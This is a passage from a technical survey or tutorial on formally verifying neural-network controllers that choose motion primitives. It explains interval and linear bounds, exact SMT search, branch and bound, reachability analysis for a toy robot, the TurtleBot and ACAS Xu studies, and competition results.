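A funnel bounds the robot's motion once the selector has picked a primitive, but a proof must also establish which primitives the selector can pick. The robot could be in many states when the selector chooses, so its sensor readings could lie anywhere in some set X, and different readings in X may lead to different choices. The proof therefore needs a list of every primitive that the selector would choose for at least one reading in X. A sound method never omits such a primitive, but it may list others that the selector would never choose, and the rest of the proof then has to cover movements that never happen.

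The usual approach is to ask a separate question about each primitive. Primitive i belongs on the list if some reading x in X satisfies

> s_i(x) ≥ s_j(x) for every other primitive j,

where s_i(x) is the score of primitive i. The tie rule determines whether "≥" or ">" is correct. The small robot chooses F in a tie, so ruling out F requires a strictly higher score for some other primitive, while ruling out L only requires F to score at least as high. For readings between 0.6 and 0.8, the score of F exceeds that of L by m − 0.6. This difference is zero at a reading of 0.6, which is enough to rule out L.

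A verification tool receives such a question as a network, a condition on its inputs and a condition on its outputs. It searches for an input that meets both conditions and returns either "satisfiable", along with that input, or "unsatisfiable". Engineers normally write the output condition to describe unwanted behaviour, so an input that the tool finds is a counterexample, and "unsatisfiable" proves that no input meeting the input condition causes the behaviour. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, give the example of a robot that goes forward, left or right depending on its laser distance readings. The input condition covers all readings with an obstacle directly ahead, and the output condition is that "forward" has the highest score. They consider tools for single decisions the most mature ones available for verifying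 policies that learn by trial and error from rewards.

### Bounding each score separately

Interval propagation is the cheapest method. It replaces every number in the network with a range that is certain to contain it, working through the layers one at a time. The small robot's first reading lies between 0.2 and 0.45, because the robot starts in that strip and its sensor is exact. The ranges for the four hidden units are:

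| Hidden unit | Range before ReLU | Range after ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU(m) | 0.2 to 0.45 | 0.2 to 0.45 |
| ReLU(−m) | −0.45 to −0.2 | 0 |
| ReLU(m − 0.3) | −0.1 to 0.15 | 0 to 0.15 |
| ReLU(−m − 0.3) | −0.75 to −0.5 | 0 |

The score of L therefore lies in [0.2, 0.45], the score of R is 0, and the score of F lies in [0, 0.3]. L always scores higher than R, but the ranges of L and F overlap between 0.2 and 0.3, so interval propagation cannot rule out F.

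The overlap is misleading, because F scores 0.3 only at a reading of 0.45 and L scores 0.2 only at a reading of 0.2. Both scores depend on the same reading, but the calculation treats them as independent. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) point out in *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the over-estimate grows with the width of the input range, so the method may be inconclusive for a large set of readings. Its proofs are sound, and it takes little more computation than running the network twice.

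### Bounding the difference between two scores

Subtracting the two ranges doesn't help, since the lowest value of L minus the highest value of F is −0.1. The remedy is to write the difference as a formula in m before bounding it. For positive readings,

> L − F = m − 2 ReLU(m − 0.3).

Linear relaxation then encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. If the input z of a ReLU ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u, then

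> αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. Here z is m − 0.3, which ranges from −0.1 to 0.15, so ReLU(m − 0.3) is at most 0.6(m − 0.2). Substituting this gives

> L − F ≥ m − 1.2(m − 0.2) = 0.24 − 0.2m.

The right-hand side falls as m increases and equals 0.15 at m = 0.45. L therefore scores at least 0.15 more than F for every allowed start, so the selector can only choose L.

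In this example, 0.15 is also the true minimum. In a deeper network, software carries the linear bounds back layer by layer from the score difference to the inputs. Every ReLU whose input can change sign leaves a gap between its two lines, and these gaps accumulate. Some tools adjust α separately for each ReLU to make the final bound as tight as possible. Linear relaxation is still an over-approximation, so a negative lower bound on L − F would not show that the selector can choose F.

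### Searching exactly

An exact method either proves that the selector cannot choose a primitive or finds a reading for which it does. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains that a network without activation functions is a set of linear equations, which standard linear programming handles easily. Each ReLU adds two cases, because it is active if its input is non-negative and inactive otherwise. Once the state of every ReLU is fixed, the problem is linear again.

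The small robot's four hidden units have 16 combinations of states. For readings between 0.2 and 0.45, the signs of three inputs are already certain, which leaves two cases:

- If m ≤ 0.3, the score of F is 0 and the score of L is at least 0.2.
- If m ≥ 0.3, the score of F is 2m − 0.6, which equals the score of L only at m = 0.6, outside the range.

F cannot win in either case, so this is a second proof that the selector chooses L.

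A network with n ReLUs can require checking 2^n cases. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers, which combine either-or logic with arithmetic, are designed to avoid most of this work. *Reluplex* (2017) presents an SMT solver for ReLU networks. The solver first ignores the ReLU conditions and solves the linear part, then splits a ReLU into its two cases only when necessary. This let it handle networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could. It was tested on ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance system with five possible turn commands, which consists of 45 networks with 300 ReLUs each.

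The exact problem is NP-complete, as *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) notes. It is this hard because ReLU networks can encode logic formulas. Let inputs a, b and c, each between 0 and 1, represent statements, with 0 for false and 1 for true. The expression a − ReLU(2a − 1) is zero only when a is exactly 0 or 1, so requiring it to be zero excludes the values in between. The clause "a or b or not c" is false only when a and b are 0 and c is 1, and ReLU(c − a − b) equals 1 in that case and 0 otherwise. A tool that could always decide quickly whether some input makes all such expressions zero could also decide quickly whether any given logic formula can be true, and nobody knows a fast algorithm for that. The neural network verification contest described by Ladner and colleagues includes 100 networks built from formulas in this way, half of them satisfiable,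 to check whether tools give correct answers.

### Splitting only where the bounds fail

Branch and bound combines cheap bounds with exact search. It bounds the whole set of readings, and if the result is inconclusive, it splits the set and bounds each part. In the small example, one split is enough to make plain interval propagation succeed:

| Readings | Score of L | Score of F |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.325 | 0.2 to 0.325 | 0 to 0.05 |
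| 0.325 to 0.45 | 0.325 to 0.45 | 0.05 to 0.3 |

L wins in both rows. Interval propagation needs more splits as the readings get closer to a threshold. For readings from 0.2 to 0.59, where L still wins everywhere, it needs at least six parts, and the last must be narrower than 0.01. Linear relaxation proves the same result without a split. The number of parts also grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so halving the range of each of nine sensors produces 512 parts. Tools can instead split on the state of a ReLU, treating it as active in one branch and inactive in the other. For a ReLU network, continuing until every ReLU has a fixed state makes the method exact, but the computation takes exponential time in the worst case.

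For readings between −0.4 and 0.4, the small robot's selector chooses F only at 0, where all scores tie. Splitting this range can never settle the choice by bounds alone, because the bounds cannot show that L or R always wins in a part containing 0, however small. ProVe, the tool that Corsi and colleagues use, stops splitting at a chosen minimum size. The proof is still sound if it then treats F as possible in the remaining part. An exact solver would return m = 0, a reading that random tests would almost certainly never find.

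### A study of 780 navigation policies

Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, applied exact search to a small real robot, the TurtleBot 3, which has to reach a target without a map. Its network takes seven laser distance readings, spaced 30° apart across the half-circle in front of the robot, and the target's distance and direction. The network has two hidden layers of 16 ReLUs and scores three actions. FORWARD moves the robot 5 cm, and LEFT and RIGHT turn it 30° on the spot.

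Amir and colleagues trained policies with three reinforcement learning algorithms, DDQN, Reinforce and PPO, and kept only those with a success rate of at least 96 per cent during training. This left 780 policies, 260 from each algorithm. Success rate, the usual measure of performance, gave little reason to prefer one policy to another. They then used a solver called Marabou to check six properties of each policy, for a total of 4,680 queries.

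Three of the properties concern a collision in the next step or two. The input condition places an obstacle between 0.135 and 0.185 m away on one laser beam, either straight ahead, 30° left or 30° right. All the other beams measure at least 0.2 m, so the robot has room to turn, and the target can be in any direction. The query checks whether FORWARD can have the highest score under these conditions, which would violate the property.

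The other three properties concern loops in which the robot turns on the spot forever. In an alternating loop, it switches between right and left turns, while in a left or right cycle it keeps turning the same way. These policies are deterministic and have no memory, so a robot that returns to an earlier configuration will repeat the same actions forever. Checking for an alternating loop therefore takes a query about two consecutive decisions, and checking for a full cycle takes one about 12, since 12 turns of 30° make a circle.

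A query about several decisions has to relate the readings at one step to those at the next, or obstacles could appear and vanish between steps. Without a map this is difficult for a forward move, because every distance changes in a way that depends on the obstacles' shapes. Turning on the spot is much simpler. The turning angle equals the angle between neighbouring beams, so after a right turn each beam points where its right-hand neighbour pointed before:

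> readings before the turn: l1, l2, l3, l4, l5, l6, l7
> readings after the turn: l2, l3, l4, l5, l6, l7, l8

Only l8 is new. Amir and colleagues call this the sliding window. It keeps the obstacles in place and leaves the solver far less to search, because the 84 readings in a full cycle measure distances in only 12 directions.

The table gives the number of policies, out of 260 for each algorithm, that violated each property.

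| Property | DDQN | Reinforce | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision, obstacle ahead | 248 | 254 | 197 |
| Collision, obstacle ahead and to the left | 259 | 255 | 196 |
| Collision, obstacle ahead and to the right | 258 | 252 | 207 |
| Alternating loop | 260 | 145 | 214 |
| Left cycle | 56 | 5 | 26 |
| Right cycle | 56 | 120 | 30 |

Of the 780 policies, 752 violated at least one collision property, and only two, both trained with PPO, passed all six checks. One bad combination of readings is enough for a violation, so these counts don't measure how often a flaw would cause a crash.

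Solving time rose steeply with the number of decisions. Queries usually took seconds for one decision, minutes for two and hours for 12. This is consistent with the growth in the number of ReLUs, since 12 copies of the network contain 384 of them instead of 32. The solver timed out after 12 hours on 9.6 per cent of all queries. These were all queries about full cycles, and they made up nearly three in ten of the queries of that kind.

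Amir and colleagues compared the solver with a gradient attack, which starts from one input and repeatedly changes it in the direction that raises the score of the unwanted action. The attack found 1,421 collision violations and the solver found 2,126. For DDQN and PPO policies, the attack missed more than 40 per cent of the violations. It took only 40 steps from one starting point, the centre of the allowed ranges, so a longer search from many points might have narrowed the difference.

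The same kind of query can measure how cautious a policy is. Amir and colleagues searched for the shortest distance to an obstacle ahead at which a policy would still choose FORWARD. Two policies had passed every check. For the first, this distance was slightly over 0.42 m. The second never moved forward with an obstacle closer than 0.88 m. A robot using the second policy may be unable to reach a target close to an obstacle.

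When run on a physical TurtleBot, policies that the solver had rejected did collide or get stuck in loops. This supports the solver's counterexamples, but not its "unsatisfiable" results.

Those results are weaker than they appear because the queries counted a violation only if the unwanted action won by more than a set margin. Amir and colleagues introduced this margin to make the three algorithms comparable. For the collision queries, it was larger than the gap between the two highest scores in 75 per cent of sampled decisions. A policy could therefore pass the check and still choose FORWARD in front of an obstacle, provided FORWARD's lead did not exceed the margin. For the small robot, any positive margin would hide the choice of F at a reading of 0.

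The input conditions also leave a gap. The query for an obstacle straight ahead requires the two neighbouring beams to measure at least 0.2 m, but a flat wall 0.16 m ahead is only about 0.185 m away along those beams. The query therefore covers a narrow post at that distance but not a wall.

### What later verifiers can do

Verification tools have improved greatly since *Reluplex*, whose original runs on ACAS Xu took from seconds to days, with some never finishing. In the 2026 contest, Ladner and colleagues gave each tool 116 seconds for each of 186 ACAS Xu queries. Three tools answered all of them, proving 139 properties and finding counterexamples to the other 47. A deliberately simple tool, which tries a gradient attack and then linear relaxation without any splitting, settled 49.5 per cent, so branch and bound accounts for the other half.

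The contest has also grown, from eight teams in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025) to eleven in 2026. α,β-CROWN, which combines linear relaxation with branch and bound on graphics processors, won in 2026. Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University created in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, finished close behind and returned no incorrect results in the main part of the contest.

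The TurtleBot's network has about a tenth as many ReLUs as an ACAS Xu network, and current tools can readily check single decisions by selectors this small. They can't yet do so reliably for selectors that work from camera images. On a set of image classifiers that the organisers chose partly for their difficulty, α,β-CROWN settled 63.3 per cent of the queries, and no other tool settled more. Marzari and colleagues similarly report that, for control policies, tools based on linear relaxation outperform exact solvers as the number of queries grows. This matters for a selector because a proof may need one query per primitive for each of thousands of small sets of readings.

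Queries about several decisions have also become easier to write because the version of the contest's specification language introduced in 2026, unlike the original, can describe properties that involve running the same network more than once, as the TurtleBot's loops do. The organisers also hope eventually to require every "unsatisfiable" answer to come with a proof that a separate program can check. This would help here because whenever a tool wrongly rules out a primitive, the rest of the safety proof omits a movement that the robot may make.

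Some tools compute the whole region of readings for which the network picks a given action, rather than just giving a yes-or-no answer. This is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logic formula. In a comparison by Marzari and colleagues on an aircraft collision-avoidance network, an exact method took 6,352 seconds. An approximate method called PREMAP found 90.8 per cent of the region in 12.8 seconds, and a probabilistic one found about as much in 0.3 seconds with an error of 0.06 per cent. Partial regions help engineers find and repair faults, but they can't be used for a safety proof, which requires a region that contains every such reading.

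### What a safe choice leaves open

Corsi and colleagues measured how rare the remaining violations can be. They trained 25 agents to cross a grid with obstacles, choosing among four moves. Each agent completed 500 test runs, or about 120,000 moves, without a collision. But ProVe found inputs for which agents moved into an obstacle that their sensors had detected. These inputs made up between 0.05 and 0.09 per cent of the input space, depending on the random seed in training. When started near such inputs, the agents collided in roughly 1 to 2 per cent of runs.

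In that grid, checking single decisions would be enough to prove that an agent never collides, because every move has a fixed result and the properties cover every input and every direction in which an obstacle could be. A sequence of choices can't cause a collision if none of the individual choices can. The check would not prove that the agent reaches the target, and the runs in which these agents neither collided nor reached it ended in infinite loops.

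The TurtleBot queries prove less. They cover collisions only within the next two steps and only for the listed obstacle positions. A policy that passes all six could still drive into a dead end. Even without turning on the spot, it could fail to arrive, for example by driving round the same furniture forever. No query about a longer sequence includes a forward move, because predicting the readings after that move would require a map.

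Checking more states does not close this gap. In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, He, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained policies that output continuous commands instead of choosing from a list. At each state they evaluated, they bounded all the commands a policy could give under small sensing errors, then measured the share of states where all of those commands were within safety margins. Their method, which they also ran on a physical Jackal robot, did best, with 99.1 per cent of states safe and collisions in 1.7 per cent of runs. But TD3, a standard method, collided in 15.0 per cent of runs with 98.4 per cent of states safe, while RCPO collided in 4.0 per cent of runs with 97.4 per cent safe. A high share of safe decisions therefore does not guarantee a low collision rate, because a run contains many decisions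 and a single bad one can end it.

For the small robot, the result L − F ≥ 0.15 determines the choice of primitive only for the first second of motion. When L ends, y can be anywhere from 0.6 to 1.05, and the selector chooses again from there.

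## How are collision avoidance and arrival proved over a sequence of choices?

Proving the whole reach-avoid property requires following the robot from one choice to the next. The analysis starts with the set of states in which the robot may be choosing, lists the primitives the selector could pick there, and uses each primitive's funnel to bound where the robot can end up. Those end states become the starting set for the next choice. This is forward reachability analysis, and the tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) calls the resulting chain of sets a forward reachable tube.

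### Three choices by the small robot

From every allowed start, the small robot's selector chooses L, which ends with x between 0.9 and 1.1 and y between 0.6 and 1.05. The sensor is exact, so the next reading is also between 0.6 and 1.05, and the selector always chooses F in that range. F ends with x between 1.8 and 2.2 and y between 0.5 and 1.15.

The threshold of 0.6 between L and F now lies inside the range of possible readings, so the proof has to follow two branches:

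| Choice | y before the choice | Primitive | x afterwards | y afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 to 0.45 | L | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.6 to 1.05 |
| 2 | 0.6 to 1.05 | F | 1.8 to 2.2 | 0.5 to 1.15 |
| 3, lower branch | 0.5 to 0.6 | L | 2.7 to 3.3 | 0.9 to 1.2 |
| 3, upper branch | 0.6 to 1.15 | F | 2.7 to 3.3 | 0.5 to 1.25 |

Runs in both branches end with x in [2.7, 3.3] and y in [0.5, 1.25]. The goal covers x in [2.6, 3.4] and y in [0.4, 1.4], so every run arrives. Only two of the 27 conceivable sequences, L-F-L and L-F-F, can occur.

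The robot must also avoid the obstacle while the primitives are running. The funnel of L already rules out a collision during the first primitive. During the second, y is at least 0.6 − 0.1t after t seconds and never falls below 0.5. It also stays at or above 0.5 in both branches of the third. The top of the forbidden rectangle is at y = 0.3, so the robot's centre stays at least 0.2 m above it during the second and third primitives. With a perfect sensor, the small robot therefore has the reach-avoid property.

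### The general algorithm

Clavière and colleagues automated this kind of calculation for controllers that pick from a finite set of commands. Their algorithm works on pairs, each consisting of a box of states and the command that is active in all of them:

1. Cover the allowed starts with boxes, and pair each box with the command active at the start.
2. For each pair, propagate the box through the equations of motion for one control period. This gives a box that contains every state the system can pass through during the period, and a smaller one that contains every state it can be in at the end.
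3. Bound the network's scores over the box, and list every command that could win.
4. Pair the end box with each command on the list, so that a list of three commands produces three new pairs.
5. Set aside any pair that lies entirely inside the goal, and repeat from step 2 with the others until none remain or time runs out.

If no box from step 2 touches an unsafe state and every pair has reached the goal in time, the system is proved safe until it finishes.

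The aircraft controller that Clavière and colleagues analysed differs from the small robot's in two ways. It may take up to a full period to compute a command, so each command takes effect one period after the measurement it is based on. In step 3, the algorithm therefore uses the box from the beginning of the period. The controller also contains several networks, and the active command determines which one runs next. Because each box is paired with exactly one command, the algorithm can select the correct network to analyse.

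Step 2 can give a poor result if a single box encloses a curved path, because the corners of the box contain many states that the aircraft never visits. Clavière and colleagues divide each period into ten shorter intervals and compute a box for each. The ten boxes follow the curve much more closely than a single box.

The algorithm is sound by induction over the choices. At the start, every possible state lies in some pair, together with its actual command. Suppose this is still true after j periods, and consider any real run of the system. Its state after one more period lies in the end box, because the propagation in step 2 omits no reachable state. Its next command is on the list, because the score bounds in step 3 omit no possible winner. Step 4 has therefore created a pair that contains both, so the claim holds after j + 1 periods. Between choices, the larger box from step 2 contains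 the run. Clavière and colleagues assume that the starting state determines everything that follows, but the same argument covers wind and slip if step 2 uses funnels.

### Why avoidance and arrival need different tests

A proof of collision avoidance must show that the reachable sets do not intersect the unsafe region on any branch at any moment, since one unsafe state is enough for a crash.

To prove arrival, the final set of every branch must lie completely within the goal. If a final set only partly overlaps the goal, some runs may miss it. All runs may miss it, because the set is an over-approximation and the overlap might contain only states that the robot cannot reach. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) combines the arrival test with the collision avoidance test for systems with a single chain of sets. It certifies a start if every set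 in the chain lies within the safe region and the last one also lies within the goal.

Clavière and colleagues' algorithm is more flexible. It sets each pair aside as soon as that pair is in the goal, so different branches may finish after different numbers of choices, as the reach-avoid property allows. However, all the states in a pair must be in the goal at the same moment. If the front half of a box enters the goal one period before the rear half and has left by the time the rear half arrives, the algorithm never detects arrival, even though every run has reached the goal. Clavière and colleagues note that the check works well if the system tends to stay in the goal once there.

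The two tests can give different answers for the same calculation, as the small robot shows. The table above cut the range of y at 0.6 before the third choice. The algorithm as listed does not cut boxes. It would pair the whole range from 0.5 to 1.15 with L and again with F:

- With F, y ends between 0.4 and 1.25, which is inside the goal.
- With L, y ends between 0.9 and 1.75, which extends beyond the goal's upper edge at 1.4.

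The algorithm still proves collision avoidance, since y never falls below 0.4 in either case. It no longer proves arrival, because it now includes runs in which a robot at y = 1.15 moves further left, although the selector would never choose L there.

A verifier can also check the whole property in a single query. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) describes methods that add the reach-avoid conditions to the network as extra layers and then check whether any input satisfies them. It also describes bounding several steps at once by joining copies of the network and the equations of motion into one large computation. The TurtleBot queries about 12 consecutive turns had this form. Such a computation preserves the connection between a state and its successors, which is lost when the states at each step are bounded by a separate box, but it grows with every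 choice.

### How branches multiply

If the selector could pick any of P primitives at each of K choices, the algorithm would have to follow P^K branches. The aircraft in Clavière and colleagues' study chooses among five turn rates every second for 20 seconds, so in the worst case one starting box would lead to 5^20 branches, or about 95 trillion.

Whenever the number of box-command pairs exceeds a chosen limit, the algorithm merges boxes. It finds the two boxes with the same command whose centres are closest, replaces them with the smallest box that contains both, and repeats this until the number of pairs is back within the limit. The work then grows only in proportion to the number of choices. With a limit of five pairs, each starting box requires at most 100 one-second propagations over 20 seconds. The limit cannot be lower than the number of commands, because the algorithm never merges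 boxes with different commands.

Merging keeps the analysis sound but makes it less precise, since the new box also covers the space between the old ones. Suppose the small robot could also start on the right of the reference line, with y between −0.45 and −0.2. From there it would choose R, and its y would end up between −1.05 and −0.6. Robots on both sides choose F next, so the algorithm may merge the two boxes. The merged box runs from y = −1.05 to 1.05, and it overlaps the obstacle during F. The proof fails, although both groups of robots pass the obstacle safely. *Collision Avoidance Verification of Multiagent Systems with Learned Policies* (2024) gives a similar example, in which an agent can pass a stationary one on either side. The analysis encloses both routes in one convex set, which therefore includes the stationary agent between them.

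Imprecision also builds up without merging, because each step starts from the enlarged set of the last. Zhang, Ruan and Xu (2023), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems*, explain that combining a good tool for networks with a good tool for dynamics can therefore still give loose results after a few control steps, a problem called the wrapping effect. When a robot chooses among primitives, a wider set also crosses more thresholds, so the analysis has to consider more primitives and follows branches that no real run takes.

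Spending more time on precision can make the whole analysis faster. Clavière, Altieri-Sambartolomé and colleagues (2022), in *Etude comparative des méthodes pour la vérification des systèmes cyber-physiques*, compared three tools on controllers with finite sets of commands. Their 225 problems came from two aircraft collision-avoidance systems and a pole balanced on a cart. On the vertical avoidance system, NNV did better than SAMBA, which implements the algorithm described above, because NNV's tighter sets kept the number of paths from exploding. But VENMAS, the exact tool, did worst on that system and scaled badly to long time horizons. It could not handle the other two systems because it requires linear dynamics. At least one tool solved 97.3 per cent of the problems.

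In the same comparison, NNV spent 95 per cent of its time on the dynamics and 5 per cent on the networks. This is encouraging for robots with a primitive library, because engineers can compute the funnels once and reuse them on every branch. The work left for each new selector is then mostly the network analysis, which takes less time.

### Where to split

As in branch and bound, splitting a box into smaller ones gives tighter bounds but takes more computation. Here it tightens the bounds on the motion as well as on the scores.

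Clavière and colleagues split only the starting boxes, dividing a box and beginning again when its proof fails. This would never work for the small robot. Even if the robot always started at exactly y = 0.2, the errors of the first two primitives would spread y over the range from 0.5 to 0.9. Pairing that whole range with L gives values up to 1.5, which is still outside the goal. Splitting the starting boxes cannot remove the uncertainty that disturbances add after the robot starts. Clavière and colleagues' aircraft model has no disturbances, so it avoids this difficulty.

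The remedy is to split the range when the controller chooses a primitive. Cutting the range from 0.5 to 1.15 exactly at the threshold gives the result in the table. An algorithm that doesn't know the threshold could halve the range instead. The lower half, from 0.5 to 0.825, would reach 1.425 under L and miss the goal by 2.5 cm. Halving it again would succeed, because L is then possible only from 0.5 to 0.6625, and it takes that part no further than 1.2625. For a selector with many inputs, the boundary between two choices is usually a bent surface that no box can follow exactly, so repeated halving is the practical option.

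Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2023), in *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, developed a method that decides when and where to split. It propagates each box for a fraction of a control period, measures how fast the box is growing, and goes back to divide it if it would be too wide by the end of the period. The new parts can reuse the network bounds computed for the larger box, so some of the gain in precision takes little extra computation. On one benchmark, the method was 33 per cent more accurate than earlier splitting algorithms and took a quarter of the time. Harapanahalli and colleagues designed it for networks with continuous outputs, so it splits according to the width of the box and does not account for the thresholds between commands.

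### Aircraft that may collide

Clavière and colleagues tested their algorithm on ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. An encounter lasts as long as another aircraft, the intruder, is within 8,000 feet of the drone, and a collision means that the two are less than 500 feet apart. They assumed that both aircraft fly at the same altitude, the drone at a constant 700 feet per second and the intruder in a straight line at a constant 600 feet per second. Under these assumptions, only five of the system's 45 networks are needed.

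The intruder can appear anywhere on a circle around the drone. Clavière and colleagues divided this circle into 629 arcs and the intruder's possible headings into 316 ranges, which made 198,764 starting boxes. A single starting box would have been useless because a box that contains the whole circle also contains the drone. If the proof failed for a box, they halved its two position ranges and its heading range to make eight smaller boxes, and they repeated this up to twice.

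The analysis ran for about 12 days and proved the system safe for 90.3 per cent of the possible starts. The share was only around 75 per cent when the intruder approached from the front left or front right, compared with 85 to 100 per cent elsewhere. Those regions also took the longest to analyse, at about 50,000 seconds for each 500-foot section of the circle, against 1,000 or less for the others. Whether the system is safe for the remaining 9.7 per cent of starts is unknown. Many of the failed proofs could be due to imprecision, because the limit of five pairs forced the algorithm to merge boxes often.

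Real collisions also occur under other flight conditions. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) examined the whole range of speeds for which the networks were designed, with encounters that begin with the aircraft more than 60,000 feet apart. They searched backwards from collisions and replayed the results with the original networks. It usually took less than a minute to find a case in which the aircraft came within 500 feet of each other, even though they assumed perfect sensors, immediate turns and an intruder that never changes course.

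In one of these cases, the drone was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back into danger. In another, the command switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision. At that moment, the measured angle to the intruder jumped from −180° to 180°. Both values describe the same direction, but they are very different inputs to the network. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause of the collision.

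Random testing would probably have missed many of these cases. Bak and Tran simulated batches of 1.5 million encounters at equal altitude and found an average of 17 collisions per batch. When the aircraft began at different altitudes and converged, the average was 0.07, so most batches would contain none.

### What no algorithm can decide

The reach-avoid property sets a limit of K choices. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) proves that, without such a limit, no algorithm can always determine whether a system controlled by a ReLU network will reach a given set of states. This holds even for a single starting state and a network with three inputs, three outputs, six hidden layers and integer weights. It also holds when the physical part of the system simply sets each new state to the network's last output.

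Schilling and Zimmermann's proof uses a two-counter machine, a simple program that stores two whole numbers. Its instructions can add 1 to a number, subtract 1 from it, or jump to another line if it is zero. No algorithm can solve the halting problem for these machines, which is to determine whether any given program will eventually stop. Schilling and Zimmermann built a network that takes the current line and the two numbers and returns their values after one instruction. Running the closed loop therefore runs the program, and the system reaches the target set exactly when the program stops. An algorithm that could always solve the reachability problem could also solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists.

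This result still holds when the controller chooses from a finite library. Suppose a robot's state has three coordinates, one for the line and one for each of the two numbers. Each instruction changes them by one of finitely many fixed amounts, so every possible change can be a motion primitive, and a ReLU network can give the highest score to the right one. The argument assumes unlimited space, since the numbers can grow without bound, and error-free movement and sensing.

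Schilling and Zimmermann also identified a class of systems for which part of the problem is solvable. If a system switches among finitely many modes and moves linearly in each, an algorithm can check exactly whether the system can reach the target after one step, after two steps, and so on. This search eventually ends if the target is reachable and runs forever if it is not. When the target is a collision, the algorithm will therefore detect every unsafe system but can run forever on a safe one. Limiting the number of choices to K solves this problem, because the search can stop after K steps.

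For robots with such linear movements, including the small robot, the bounded reach-avoid problem is therefore decidable in principle, although the exact calculation may take far too long. A time limit does not help in the same way if the equations of motion are nonlinear, because an algorithm may be unable to compute even the motion between two choices exactly. A proof for a particular system may still be possible, even without a time limit, as Prebet and colleagues' single-lane proof shows.

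### The 2026 competition for closed-loop tools

An annual competition shows what current software can prove about complete control loops. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) reports that four tools took part in 2026: CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach. They ran on the same hardware and attempted 12 benchmarks, some with several variants. The organisers do not rank the tools.

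The table shows the results of three of them on a selection of problems. A time means that the tool proved the required property.

| Problem | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeps its distance from a braking car | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Unicycle-like car reaches a goal | 8.0 s | 10.5 s | 7.1 s |
| Robot avoids an obstacle and reaches a goal, standard network | 412 s | 135 s | No proof |
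| The same task, network trained for robustness | 2.3 s | 22.5 s | 7.6 s |
| Quadrotor reaches and holds an altitude | 33.4 s | 3,466 s | Inconclusive |
| Double pendulum stays within limits, less robust network | Inconclusive | 67.3 s | 825 s |
| Pole balances on a cart | 227 s, for a smaller starting set | Inconclusive | Not reported |
| Spacecraft keeps to a speed limit while docking | Inconclusive | Not reported | Inconclusive |

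The fourth tool, immrax, assumes that the network updates its command continuously instead of at fixed intervals, so its results describe different systems. For a single pendulum, for example, the other three tools proved the required property, while immrax found a violation under continuous control.

Large differences between tools often come from splitting the starting set. For the quadrotor, CROWN-Reach split it into 1,024 parts and took almost an hour. JuliaReach succeeded only with a starting set a hundred times smaller in each direction. The cart and pole are difficult because the network makes a decision every 0.02 seconds, or 500 in ten seconds, and the over-approximation can grow at each one. Motion primitives have an advantage here because one choice can cover a second or more of movement.

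The obstacle benchmark is the closest to the small robot's task. A simplified wheeled robot starts near the point (3, 3), must avoid a square obstacle between 1 and 2 on both axes, and must be in a square around the origin after six seconds. Under the standard timing, three tools proved this for the network trained for robustness, and CORA took about a 180th as long on that network as on the ordinary one. But both networks return two continuous commands every 0.2 seconds. A set of states therefore leads to a range of similar commands, so the analysis can usually keep the states together as one set and never has to handle a discrete choice, such as whether to turn left or go straight.

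Only one of the 12 benchmarks, VerticalCAS, involves a choice from a list. It helps an aircraft avoid another by climbing or descending. Every second, one of its nine small networks scores nine possible instructions to the pilot, and the system issues the highest-scoring one. The aircraft must stay more than 100 feet above or below the other at each of the next ten steps. CORA and CROWN-Reach tested four initial climb rates, each with two assumptions about how hard the pilot accelerates. Both tools proved safety in three of the eight cases and found violations in the other five, taking less than 0.4 seconds per case.

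Those times reveal little about how much computation branching adds, because CROWN-Reach checks at each step that only one instruction is possible and so follows a single path. The full benchmark also lets the pilot choose among several accelerations at each step, but the tools fixed this choice in advance to either the middle value or the one that brings the aircraft closest together. A different acceleration could lead to a different instruction later, so even the closest-approach cases do not cover every sequence of accelerations the pilot could choose. The benchmark has no goal to reach. CORA and JuliaReach needed custom code because neither directly supports systems that switch between networks in discrete time.

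The competition's networks are also small, with fewer than a thousand neurons and at most five hidden layers, and the set of solved problems has hardly changed since 2025. The main improvement was in speed. JuliaReach cut its time for the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14. *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification* (Sheikhi and Bak, 2023) proposed the aircraft system with five turn commands as a benchmark for the competition. This benchmark would test repeated choices among discrete commands much more thoroughly, but it was not among the 12 problems used in 2026.

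## From which starting states is the robot safe?

The proof for the small robot works forwards from a given strip of starting positions, so it covers only that strip. An operator who wants to know everywhere the robot can safely start needs a map of the whole state space, as do engineers who want to find the states where a selector still needs work.

### The small robot's safe starts

One way to build such a map is to work backwards from the goal and the obstacle to the states that lead there. Disturbances complicate this, because a single state can lead to many others. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, therefore distinguish states that must reach a set from states that may reach it. If next(s, t) contains every state the system can be in t steps after s, then

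> s must reach X in t steps if next(s, t) lies entirely inside X, and
> s may reach X in t steps if next(s, t) overlaps X.

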